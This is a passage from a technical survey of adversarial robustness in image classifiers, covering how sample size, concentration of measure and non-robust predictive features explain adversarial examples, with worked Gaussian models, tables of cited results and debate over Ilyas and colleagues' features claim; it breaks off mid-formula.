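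In general, the gap grows until n is of the order of

(σ/μ)² · log(1 / (1 − ε/μ)),

where μ is now the mean of the single coordinate. This number increases without limit as ε approaches μ. If ε is greater than μ, the sample average settles below the budget, adversarial training discards the coordinate for good, and the gap keeps growing towards a positive limit.

These results do not imply that robust error rises with more data. An attacker with a budget above μ can reverse the coordinate's mean, so discarding the coordinate is the right response. The gap grows because the ordinary rule keeps using it. The loss also exaggerates the gap, because larger scores lower the loss even when the label is already correct.

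Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations of linear regression. With normally distributed inputs, the gap kept widening up to 20 examples, the largest sample they tried, even at a budget of 0.05. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a regression problem in which adversarial training can also do worse than ordinary training on a finite sample, but the two methods reach the same optimal solution with unlimited data. Whether the gap eventually closes depends on the problem and, in the Gaussian case, on whether the budget exceeds the signal.

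### When adversarial training raises robust error

With a small sample, adversarial training can increase robust error instead of reducing it. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for "directed attacks", which concentrate on the informative part of the input.

In their linear model, the first coordinate determines the label and the others are noise. Suppose the first coordinate is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the 999 noise coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by up to 4. A classifier that uses only the sign of that coordinate is always correct, with or without an attack.

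A learner with 50 training examples does not find this rule. There are so many noise coordinates that some combination of them separates the training set perfectly by chance, with a margin of about 4.4. Ordinary training by gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier, which weights the first coordinate and this noise combination in proportion to the separation each provides, a ratio of 6 to 4.4.

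Adversarial training moves every training example 4 units towards the boundary along the first coordinate, which leaves a separation of only 2 along that coordinate. The noise still provides a separation of 4.4, so the adversarially trained classifier relies on it more than the ordinary classifier does. The noise doesn't help to classify new inputs, and under attack the adversarially trained classifier has an error of about 18%, compared with about 0.3% for the ordinary one.

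The theorem by Clarysse and colleagues applies to any sample with fewer examples than noise coordinates. In that range, robust error rises steadily with the budget used in training. The result also holds for an attacker with an ℓ1 budget, who may change any coordinate but does the most damage by using the whole budget on the first.

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, an ℓ∞ attacker exploits noise in thousands of weights, and the true weights spread the signal over just as many coordinates. Here the attacker instead targets the one reliable coordinate, and adversarial training makes the classifier rely on it less.

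Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in image networks. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the attacker could black out a 2 × 2 square of pixels. On images of water birds and land birds, the attacker could brighten or darken the bird, or apply motion blur to it. They tested every mask position and blur size, and a fine grid of brightness levels, so the result is unlikely to come from a weak test attack.

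Adversarial training produced a higher robust error than ordinary training when there were few training images. For changes in lighting, this happened with fewer than about 200 images. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the network's answers slightly less sensitive to the attack, but it raised standard error by more than that gain. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training increased robust error further, and stopping training early did not remove the problem.

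With more images, adversarial training had the lower robust error on both datasets. The theorem does not explain this reversal because it applies only when there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, and adversarial training always does worse in that case.

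## How a low test error still leaves mistakes nearby

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier could be right almost every time and still have a mistake near almost every input. A more general argument explains why this happens, regardless of how the classifier learned. If the data are spread over enough dimensions, even a very small set of mistakes must lie close to most inputs, an effect called concentration of measure. If this effect applies to real images, adversarial examples follow from ordinary test error, and a network can get rid of them only by making almost no mistakes.

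### A flat boundary under random noise

Take a correctly classified image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its d values. Suppose the nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance r. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, however large d is. The noise therefore causes a mistake with probability p = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Solving for the distance gives

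r = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider the case σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, or 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Random noise of that length causes a mistake only one time in a hundred, but an attacker who chooses the direction can cause one with a perturbation about a twenty-fourth as long.

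The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The next table lists the distance for σ = 0.1 at different error rates, and how many times more training examples a learner would need to reach each one from an error rate of 1%. That multiple depends on how fast the error falls with the number of examples n, so the table includes two possible rates of decrease.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Data needed if error falls as 1/√n | Data needed if error falls as 1/n |
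|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 1 × | 1 × |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 100 × | 10 × |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 10,000 × | 100 × |
| 1.6 per million | 0.47 | 37 million × | 6,100 × |

Doubling the distance to the nearest mistake requires an error rate about 6,100 times lower. Starting from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would take nearly two trillion images if error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, and about 300 million if it is inversely proportional to the number itself. The first rate is common in worst-case learning theory, and the second is the rate at which excess error falls in Efron's setting, but a real network may not follow either. If the noise makes some images truly ambiguous, the error levels off above zero and no amount of data is enough.

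### Why mistakes cannot hide

A classifier with a curved boundary might seem able to keep its mistakes out of the way. For Gaussian data, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out. If a set of mistakes has probability p, the share of all points within a distance ε of it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ),

and the set that reaches this minimum is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. With p = 1%, at least half of all points are within 2.33σ of a mistake and at least 99% are within 4.65σ. Two random points in 3,072 dimensions are typically 78σ apart.

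The same thing happens on the surface of a sphere, where mistakes covering a given share of the surface are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a round cap. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends about 11 degrees from its pole. In 500 dimensions it extends about 84 degrees, because nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A random point is therefore only about six degrees from the cap's edge.

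### The concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests the argument on data that satisfy its assumptions. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point comes from. The paper shows that, for any classifier with error rate p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about −Φ⁻¹(p)/√500.

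"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points. The network was then attacked with perturbations that keep each point on its own sphere, so its true label cannot change. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

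The theorem does not fully explain that 0.18. If the network's error rate were one in 10 million, the theorem would allow an average distance of up to about 0.23, so this network's mistakes were somewhat closer than they had to be. The theorem matched the results better in 60 smaller experiments, which combined three network designs, five training set sizes and four random starts. At each stage of training where Gilmer and colleagues could measure an error rate, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to measure.

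The theorem places no limit on a classifier that makes no mistakes, and one of the three designs could become such a classifier. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of the 500 directions, and the classifier makes no mistakes if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside this range. The classifier still made no measurable errors on random points, because a random point's length is spread over all 500 directions and the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can cause errors by shifting the length into the worst directions. Training on 50 million points brought every coefficient into range and eliminated the adversarial examples.

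In that case the vulnerability came from estimation error, much as in the Gaussian model, and 50 times more data removed it. The two-layer network was trained on as many points and remained vulnerable, so more data was not enough by itself. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data. The method links points that are less than a certain distance apart, which joins the points on the inner sphere into one dense cluster and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated.

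### Errors in noise and adversarial distance

Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to compare image networks with the flat-boundary formula. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest mistake. If the boundary is flat, that mistake should be 2.33σ from the original image.

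Most images came close to this prediction, both for ordinarily trained networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The largest deviation was in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose mistakes were further away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the networks' errors in noise, so there is no need to assume a strangely shaped boundary.

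Individual images can depart a long way from the pattern. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack reached a different wrong class, the indri, at only 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it.

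The isoperimetric inequality limits the median distance from noisy copies of an image to a mistake, but not the distance from the clean image. A network could make all its mistakes at a distance of about 5.5 from the clean image, where the noisy copies are. For clean images, the link between noise and attacks is therefore observed in trained networks rather than guaranteed. Ford and colleagues also tested the guarantee for noisy images by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. In all five networks, the median distance to a mistake was already close to the largest value possible under the inequality. Adversarial training increased that distance mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

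MNIST is an exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small perturbations, but it classified 78.2% of images correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The robust network had apparently learned to threshold its input pixels, which curves the decision boundary, so the formula for a flat boundary doesn't apply.

Errors on noisy images are also hard to remove by training. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise of σ = 0.15, drawing new noise each time an image appeared. Its accuracy in that noise was 99.9% on the training images and 77.5% on test images. The network saw practically unlimited noise during training, so it probably needed more images. This gap resembles the overfitting Schmidt and colleagues found in adversarial training.

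### A bound that covers perfect classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit on robustness that applies even to a classifier with no errors. They assume that a generative model g produces each image g(z) from a vector z of k independent standard normal variables. They also assume that g is smooth, so that a step of length t in z changes the image by at most Lt, where L is a constant.

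Any classifier of the images also divides up the space of vectors z. If no class has more than half of the probability, the other classes together have at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality, most vectors in the class are then a short step from a vector with a different label. Smoothness turns that step into a small change of the image, so the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

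1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to the same average length as z, about √k, a perturbation of length 2L is small when L is much smaller than √k. With L = 1, it is about 20% of an image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The theorem also implies that two accurate classifiers share many of their adversarial perturbations, because the same geometry applies to the regions where both give the same label.

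The bound covers any change in the classifier's label, including a correct change when the perturbed image belongs to another class. For a perfect classifier, the theorem therefore describes how close together the classes are in the data distribution, not a flaw in what the classifier learned.

Human vision challenges the argument, because the theorem applies to people too. If natural images came from a smooth generative model with very many dimensions, small perturbations would change what people see in them. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust, natural images cannot have such a distribution. They assume human robustness, and nobody can run a gradient attack on a person's visual system to check it. Still, people recognise photographs through changes that defeat an undefended network, so the data must allow more robustness than that network has.

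Measured distances are also far below the bound. Fawzi and colleagues trained generative models with k = 100 on two datasets and estimated the perturbation size that is enough to change the label of a quarter of the images. The table gives these sizes as a percentage of the average image's length. In the fourth column, the generative model must be able to produce the perturbed image.

| Network and dataset | Standard error | Upper bound | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any perturbation |
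|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SVHN | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 500 times more fragile than the bound requires, and the adversarially trained one 50 times. Fawzi and colleagues think part of this gap arises because their estimate of smoothness is too cautious. When they measured perturbations of z, which does not involve smoothness, the networks came within a factor of about 2.4 to 6.4 of the bound.

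A loose bound less easily explains the last two columns. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier can be modified so that the smallest arbitrary perturbation that changes its output is at least half as long as the smallest one that stays within the generated images. The modified classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image the generative model can produce. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the two measured distances differ by a factor of 30, so most of its weakness to arbitrary perturbations is avoidable in principle, whatever the geometry of the data.

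### How concentrated real images are

Images, unlike the spheres and the Gaussian noise above, vary more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a few directions account for most of the variation among MNIST digits. They put a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation, so that 1% of the images lay beyond it, and counted everything beyond it as a mistake. The average distance from a digit to the nearest such mistake was 6.59. The average was 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained one with an error of 1.4%. Test error alone therefore does not determine the distance, since the second network made twice as many mistakes but they were nearly four times as far away.

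Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a general test. They searched for a set that contains a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when expanded to include every point within the perturbation budget of it. Any such set gives an upper limit on the robust error that concentration makes unavoidable, and a better search can only lower that limit. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their best set grew from about 6% of the images to 18.1%.

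Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, repeated the search with half-spaces. Expanding their set by the perturbation budget raised its share of the images only from 5.2% to 6.3%. At the same budget, even the best network on RobustBench had a robust error about four times as high. Concentration of the images therefore explains very little of the robust error on CIFAR-10.

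The calculation does not show that a learner could reach 6.3%, because it assumes a classifier that is wrong only in a region chosen for its shape, and no training method places a classifier's mistakes that way. It also ignores the labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues are essential for finding the true limit.

The argument can also fail when the data occupy very little space. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that adversarial examples are inevitable for images with many pixels, provided the probability density of each class stays bounded. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that, apart from trivial cases such as a classifier that always gives the same answer, robustness requires a class to have most of its probability in a region of tiny volume. Such concentration is not sufficient, because the regions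 of different classes must also be far enough apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked the volume condition on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. The estimated volume of each class shrank at least exponentially with the number of pixels. With these volumes, the inevitability theorem's guaranteed minimum probability of an adversarial example fell below zero, so the theorem implies nothing about such images. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to create most of the images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred to a few thousand originals per class.

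Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that higher resolution made attacks easier by their measure. For the most robust network at each resolution, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this value fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. The flat-boundary formula also suggests that the change per pixel should shrink, since its distance does not depend on the number of pixels. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the images or from the design of the networks.

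## Predictive features that small perturbations can reverse

In the concentration argument, a classifier is fragile because other inputs must lie close to the ones it gets wrong. A classifier can also be fragile because it relies on patterns that do predict the label. If many weak patterns predict the label, the best rule for ordinary inputs adds them all up, but an attacker may be able to reverse every one of them with a small change to the input. Estimating this rule more accurately does not help, because the rule itself is fragile.

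### When the best rule is fragile

Zhao classifies using the sum of 10,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.03 towards the correct class. The sum is 99.87% accurate, but shifting each coordinate by 0.06 towards the wrong class reduces its accuracy to 0.13%. The construction comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

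The sum is the Bayes classifier for these data. All coordinates are equally informative, so LDA's formula gives them equal weights, and the Mahalanobis distance between the classes is 2 · 0.03 · √10,000 = 6. Summing uses the weak evidence in each coordinate efficiently, but it also lets small perturbations across many coordinates add up and reverse the prediction.

The next table shows what happens as the averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues approaches this rule. The fixed attack shifts every coordinate by 0.06 against the true label, without using the classifier's weights. The tailored attack shifts each coordinate against the sign of its learned weight.

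| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under the fixed attack | Accuracy under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.6% | 19.4% | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.13% |

The tailored attack succeeds at every sample size. The fixed attack becomes more effective with more data because all learners approach the same weights. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on different samples. A more efficient estimator would only reach the fragile rule with fewer samples. In the earlier averaging example, the attack could shift each coordinate by at most half its mean, so the true weights were robust and more data solved the problem.

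### An accurate rule and a robust rule

No rule withstands the attack in Zhao's version, because a shift of 0.03 per coordinate is enough to make the two classes identical. Tsipras and colleagues include one more feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.95 and the opposite label otherwise. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 cannot change this feature's sign, so a rule that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The Bayes classifier combines this feature with the weak ones and reaches 99.95% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to about 0.6% under attack.

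Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong class while the weak ones point to the right class. The classifier errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker reverses the weak features, which creates the same conflict in the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is correct. The classifier still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of those inputs, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

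In general, if the strong feature is correct with probability p and the classifier has a standard error of e, its accuracy under attack is at most

p · e / (1 − p).

At 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%. The bound is vacuous if p = 1, because the strong feature alone gives an accurate and robust rule. The trade-off exists only to the extent that the robust features fail to predict some labels.

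The training method also matters when data are unlimited. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak features are slightly stronger, an ordinary support vector machine has standard accuracy above 99% but accuracy below 1% under attack. Adversarial training instead finds the rule based on the strong feature.

Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain level of correlation. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Gradually adding the other pixels raised standard accuracy and reduced robustness.

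### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets contain many such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if the average stays positive under attack:

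E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, an attack lowers the strong feature's average from 0.9 to 0.84 and each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03.

Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. To build a robust training set from CIFAR-10, they first trained a network adversarially. For each training image, they then adjusted the pixels of a second, randomly chosen image until the network's feature vectors for the two images nearly matched. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Anything in the second image that the network did not use changed little and had no systematic relation to the new label.

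They built a non-robust training set the same way, but used an ordinarily trained network instead of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set without adversarial examples and tested them on the original test images. The table compares these networks with two trained on the original images. The budgets are ℓ2 lengths, and a length of 0.5 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value.

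| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set made a network somewhat robust, so changing only the data can reduce fragility. But at the larger perturbation budget, this network was less than half as robust as the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap to the network being less robust on new images than on its training images, and less robust on ordinary photographs than on images adjusted like those in the robust set.

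A second experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful information. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabeled the image as that class. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these images could still classify ordinary test images correctly.

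The new network was 63.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 when the wrong class was chosen at random, and 43.7% accurate when each class was always replaced by the next one in a fixed order. Guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed order is the harder test because the visible content of each image then consistently predicts the wrong label.

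A pattern that predicted labels only by chance in the original training set would not have helped on new images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary networks respond to predictive patterns that small perturbations can alter, and that overfitting is not the whole cause of adversarial examples. It does not measure how much of a network's robust error comes from these patterns, or show that accurate classification requires them. A learner with more data or a different design might be able to use robust features instead.

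Ilyas and colleagues consider their account consistent with the sample-size result of Schmidt and colleagues. If robust training has to discard useful features, each image contributes less information, so the learner needs more images.

### Did the relabelled images teach what they seemed to?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a weakness of the random version. Robust features are initially unrelated to the random label, but the perturbation can push them slightly towards it, and a learner can amplify the resulting weak correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust linear features of the relabelled images. Its accuracy on the original test images was 23.5% when the training labels were random, but 6.8%, which is below chance, when they followed a fixed order. Leakage therefore explains part of the result for random labels, but Goh found no sign of it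 in the fixed-order version.

Another possibility is that the new network copied the old one through its labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a network for two epochs on CIFAR-10, used it to relabel the training images and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the original test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

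Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the new network copies features from the old one. They argue that copying can produce an accurate classifier only if the copied features work on new images, which was their original claim. Wallace's result still shows that success on wrongly labelled images is not, by itself, evidence about adversarial perturbations.

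The formal definition can count a feature as useful and non-robust even when its non-robust part contains no information about the label. For example, suppose a large multiple of a pixel that is black in every image is added to a robust feature. On real images the new feature equals the old one, but an attacker can reverse it by brightening that pixel. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such combinations. They reply that a network trained on images where only the uninformative part had changed would not have learned the correct labels, so their experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition requires.

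### Adversarial examples without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that carry almost no useful information. His attack pushed an image towards a wrong class for one network while keeping the predictions of ten other networks correct. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the examples fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack.

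Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-order relabelling experiment. A network trained on his examples was 2.5% accurate on the true labels and 75.9% accurate on the shifted ones. It had learned from the visible content of the images, not from the perturbations. With the usual attack, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so even then the visible content had the larger influence. With a larger ℓ2 budget than Ilyas and colleagues used, accuracy was slightly higher on the true labels than on the shifted ones.

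He also described a dataset where the features are robust but training produces a fragile network. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a network was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on nearly all test images. The network was still robust after one epoch. Fitting the wrong labels requires the network's output to change sharply over short distances.

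Engstrom and colleagues reply that removing overfitting and other defects would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from such features. They also note that Nakkiran's examples, which did not transfer and from which a new network learned little, fit a pattern in the original paper. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones that the original adversarial examples fooled most often.

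Both causes therefore occur, and the attack used affects which one a researcher finds. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and compared the copies' average predictions before and after each perturbation. If the average barely changed, they called the example an "adversarial bug". If it changed about as much as it would between ordinary images from the two classes, the perturbation had probably altered a feature of the data.

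On CIFAR-10, small perturbations produced many bugs, while most larger ones altered features. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small budgets, and an attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to alter enough features. Crawford and colleagues found that the two types also responded differently to the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, while 86% of the non-transferable ones returned to the correct label.

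This measure assumes that networks respond alike because they use the same predictive features. The superposition experiments by Stevinson and colleagues cast some doubt on that assumption, because attacks also transferred between networks that merely had similar overlaps between concepts. The measure could therefore count shared interference as a predictive feature of the data.

The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features both because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere strongly with other features.

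### Other training objectives and other images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether non-robust features are useful beyond training with labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the first method of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained feature maps on these versions with labels and with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise. They then fitted a linear head to each feature map and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images.

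The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

This weakens the idea that such features are equally available to every learner, but the problem remains for ordinary classifiers, which train with labels. Li and colleagues also took their non-robust features from networks trained with labels, so these features may have been of little use for other training objectives. However, features taken from the other three methods also transferred poorly.

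Their tests of the robust images more directly challenge the claim that filtering the data is enough for robustness. One network trained on these images was 12.4% accurate under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In a replication at 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured accuracy under attack of 61.6% for adversarial training and 2.0% for ordinary training on the robust set. By their measure, the robust set still contained non-robust features. Li and colleagues instead suggest that part of the vulnerability comes from the network and its training.

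Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found similar features outside everyday photographs by repeating the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets. The new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, compared with 50%. The team chose the wrong labels at random, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

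Mouton and colleagues also measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on these data. On the tissue images, accuracy was 88.6% with ordinary training and 76.1% with adversarial training. After blurring, noise and other alterations to the test images, accuracy fell to 24.9% with ordinary training and 45.8% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network did better on altered images in four of the five datasets. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that robust networks can also do better on some unaltered photographs, where non-robust features mislead ordinary networks.

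The loss of accuracy on real images does not prove that a trade-off exists in the population. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy because the sample is too small, and that loss may disappear with more data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on small training sets, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it on large ones. This is consistent with a trade-off that remains as data increase, but does not prove one, because even their largest training sets were finite.

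### Directions that can be defended without a loss

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a Gaussian model where the trade-off is easy to calculate. The two classes have means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ, so the Bayes weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an independent second feature has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The second feature is the better predictor, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. It receives 40 times the weight of the first, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can reverse it by shifting its mean from 0.1 to −0.1.

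The Bayes classifier's accuracy on these data falls from 98.7% to 9.0% under attack. Its large weight on a small feature is correct, so more data would preserve it, unlike in the earlier LDA example, where the large weight was an estimation error.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that fitting the Gaussian model against a sufficiently weak attacker leaves the estimated means unchanged but replaces the covariance with

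½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ depends on the budget. The added terms make the small feature appear noisier and reduce its weight. With 1/λ = 0.1, standard accuracy in the example falls to 86.4%, while accuracy under attack rises to 79.3%. The first feature alone would give 84.1% and 78.8%, so even a non-robust feature can still be worth a small weight.

A classifier can sometimes be robust without losing accuracy, as the orientation rule for the four-pixel images of Fawzi and colleagues shows. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which only adversarial training finds the rule that is both accurate and robust.

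Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, work out when a defence costs accuracy in a linear model. The inputs are Gaussian, and a hidden weight vector determines the labels, possibly with some noise. The features come in blocks that can differ in their variance, their importance for the label and their exposure to attack. The number of examples and the number of features both grow, with a fixed ratio between them. Tanner and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

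robust error = standard error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push across the boundary.

With only one type of feature, adversarial training makes almost no difference to standard or robust error once there are many examples per feature. The remaining difference shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the ratio of examples to features. Because the attack treats all features alike, adversarial training has little effect on their relative weights. It mainly changes the length of the weight vector, which does not move the boundary.

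When there are two types of feature, the learner can shift its defence towards the less robust type. Tanner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this raises standard error and lowers boundary error, even as the number of examples per feature grows without limit. For a small enough attack budget, boundary error falls by more than standard error rises, so robust error falls. Defending all features equally also worked well in their model, because the less robust features respond most strongly to it.

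The effect of a defence depends on whether the attacked directions matter for the label. If they are aligned with the hidden weight vector, strengthening the defence eventually removes useful information, so an intermediate strength is best. Attacks along these directions can also change the input's true score, which consistent attacks do not do. If the attacked directions are on average perpendicular to the hidden weight vector, a strong enough defence reduces the boundary error to zero, so robust error equals standard error.

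The small, uninformative feature in the earlier LDA example is a harmless direction of this kind. Setting its weight to zero would reduce robust error from about 31% to 16% without raising standard error.

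## Separating finite-sample error from adversarial vulnerability

Robust error includes both attacks that can change the correct answer and attacks that work only because the classifier has learned something wrong. Vilucchio and colleagues separate the two using consistent attacks and calculate how often these attacks fool a classifier trained on a given amount of data.

### Consistent attacks

In their basic model, a weight vector w* determines the labels through the true score ⟨w*, x⟩. A learner estimates this vector from n examples and obtains the weights ŵ. A perturbation δ within the budget is a consistent attack if

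⟨w*, δ⟩ = 0 and ⟨ŵ, x + δ⟩ has the opposite sign to ⟨ŵ, x⟩.

Without the first condition this is the usual attack, which Vilucchio and colleagues call inconsistent.

The learned weights are the sum of a part parallel to w* and a perpendicular part, ŵ⊥. A consistent attack does not move the input along w*, so it can change the classifier's score only through ŵ⊥. If a point on the boundary again counts as a mistake, an ℓ2 attacker can succeed exactly when

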